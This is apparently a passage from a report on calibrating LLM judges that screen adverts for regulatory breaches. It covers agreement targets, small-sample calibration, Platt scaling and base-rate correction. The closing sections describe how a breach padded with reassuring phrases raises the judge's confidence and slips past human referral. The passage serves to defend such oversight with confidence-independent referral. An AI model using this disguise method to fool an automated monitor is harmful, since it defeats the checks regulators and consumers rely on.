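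For regulators, the most serious limitation is what counts as agreement. When breaches are as rare as in the ASA's trial, a judge that flags nothing would meet a 90% agreement target at every threshold. The regulator needs a limit on missed breaches instead, and can get one by applying the same calculation only to the adverts that experts labelled as breaches. If there are 22 such adverts and the judge flags or escalates all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is just under 10%. If the judge misses one, the regulator needs 38 such adverts to keep that bound below 10%. If 4% of adverts are breaches, finding 22 takes about 550 randomly chosen adverts, and finding 38 takes about 950.

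### Twenty labelled cases

A firm that wants probabilities as well as a threshold has to calibrate them, and small samples limit how well it can do so. Suppose a judge gives the same confidence to 20 labelled adverts and is right on 16, an observed rate of 0.80. The standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) ≈ 0.09

The 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the firm cannot tell whether the judge is right 60% of the time or 90%. Halving the error requires four times as many cases, and reducing it to 0.02 requires 400 cases. Sarkar fitted Platt scaling on 20 promotions whose scores varied, so each level of confidence had even fewer cases.

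Even twenty labelled cases are useful if they come from the task the judge will be used on. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted Platt scaling for eight small judges on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied it to another, such as summaries. In 34% of these transfers, the new probabilities had a worse Brier score than the raw ones. When they instead fitted the curve on 16 labelled cases from the new task, the score got worse in only 12%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge, the curve from another task made the score worse on average, while the curve fitted on 16 cases from the new task never did. So a small sample can be enough to correct gross overconfidence, even though it is too small to estimate the true rate to within a few points.

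After recalibration, the firm also has to choose the threshold again. When Afrin and Shihab kept it at 0.5, Platt scaling pushed many scores below it, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined cost of errors and escalations rose.

### From half the adverts to one in 25

A probability that is correct on a balanced test set becomes wrong when breaches are rare. Odds, the chance of a breach divided by the chance of compliance, make the correction easy:

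new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

A probability of 80% means odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. If half the test adverts were breaches, the base-rate odds in the test were 1. If 4% of real adverts are breaches, the base-rate odds for real adverts are 0.04/0.96 = 1/24. The base-rate odds are therefore 24 times lower for real adverts, so the odds of 4 become 4/24 = 1/6, which is a probability of 1/7, or about 14%.

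Counting adverts gives the same answer. Suppose the judge gives 20% of breaches and 5% of compliant adverts a score of 80%, so that on a balanced set four in five adverts with that score are breaches. Among 6,000 adverts with 240 breaches, 48 breaches and 288 compliant adverts would get the score, so only one in seven of those 336 adverts would be a breach. A reviewer who expected four in five would soon stop trusting the judge. The correction also lowers a 20% probability of breach to about 1%, which makes low scores more reassuring.

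The formula assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, as does the correction for safety judges' reported failure rates. Afrin and Shihab tested a correction of this type that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores. It helped in a simulation where only the mix changed, but on real changes of task it made the probabilities worse 49% of the time. Labelling a random sample of live adverts is safer.

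### Why Platt scaling cannot reorder cases

In Platt scaling, the calibrated score s rises with a × r + b, where r is the raw compliance score. If a is positive, an advert with a higher r also gets a higher s, so the scores can change but the ranking of the adverts can't. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing correction leaves the AUC unchanged.

Suppose a judge gives a plain breach a raw score of 0.20, a compliant advert 0.60, and a breach padded with reassuring phrases 0.85. With a = 4 and b = −2.4, the scores become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.73. The padded breach still scores highest, so any threshold that passes the compliant advert also passes the padded breach. A negative value of a would reverse the order, but then the plain breach would score highest.

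Good calibration on ordinary adverts is therefore no evidence of good calibration on disguised breaches, as the Consumer Duty results in Principle-Bench showed. Adding labelled examples of disguised breaches would make the calibration curve more accurate. If the judge gave these breaches the same scores as compliant adverts, and the two were equally common, the curve would give each advert a 50% probability of being a breach, and the firm would have to refer them all to a person.

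Without such labels, no calculation can find the right probability. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imagined situations in which every new case gets the same score. A quarter of the cases are breaches in one situation, and three quarters are in the other. Because the scores are identical, any method must return the same probability in both situations, and it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

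A firm that disguises a breach raises the judge's stated confidence, which makes the case less likely to be referred to a person. Referral therefore needs grounds that do not depend on confidence, such as a claim in the advert that the judge cannot check, or random selection.
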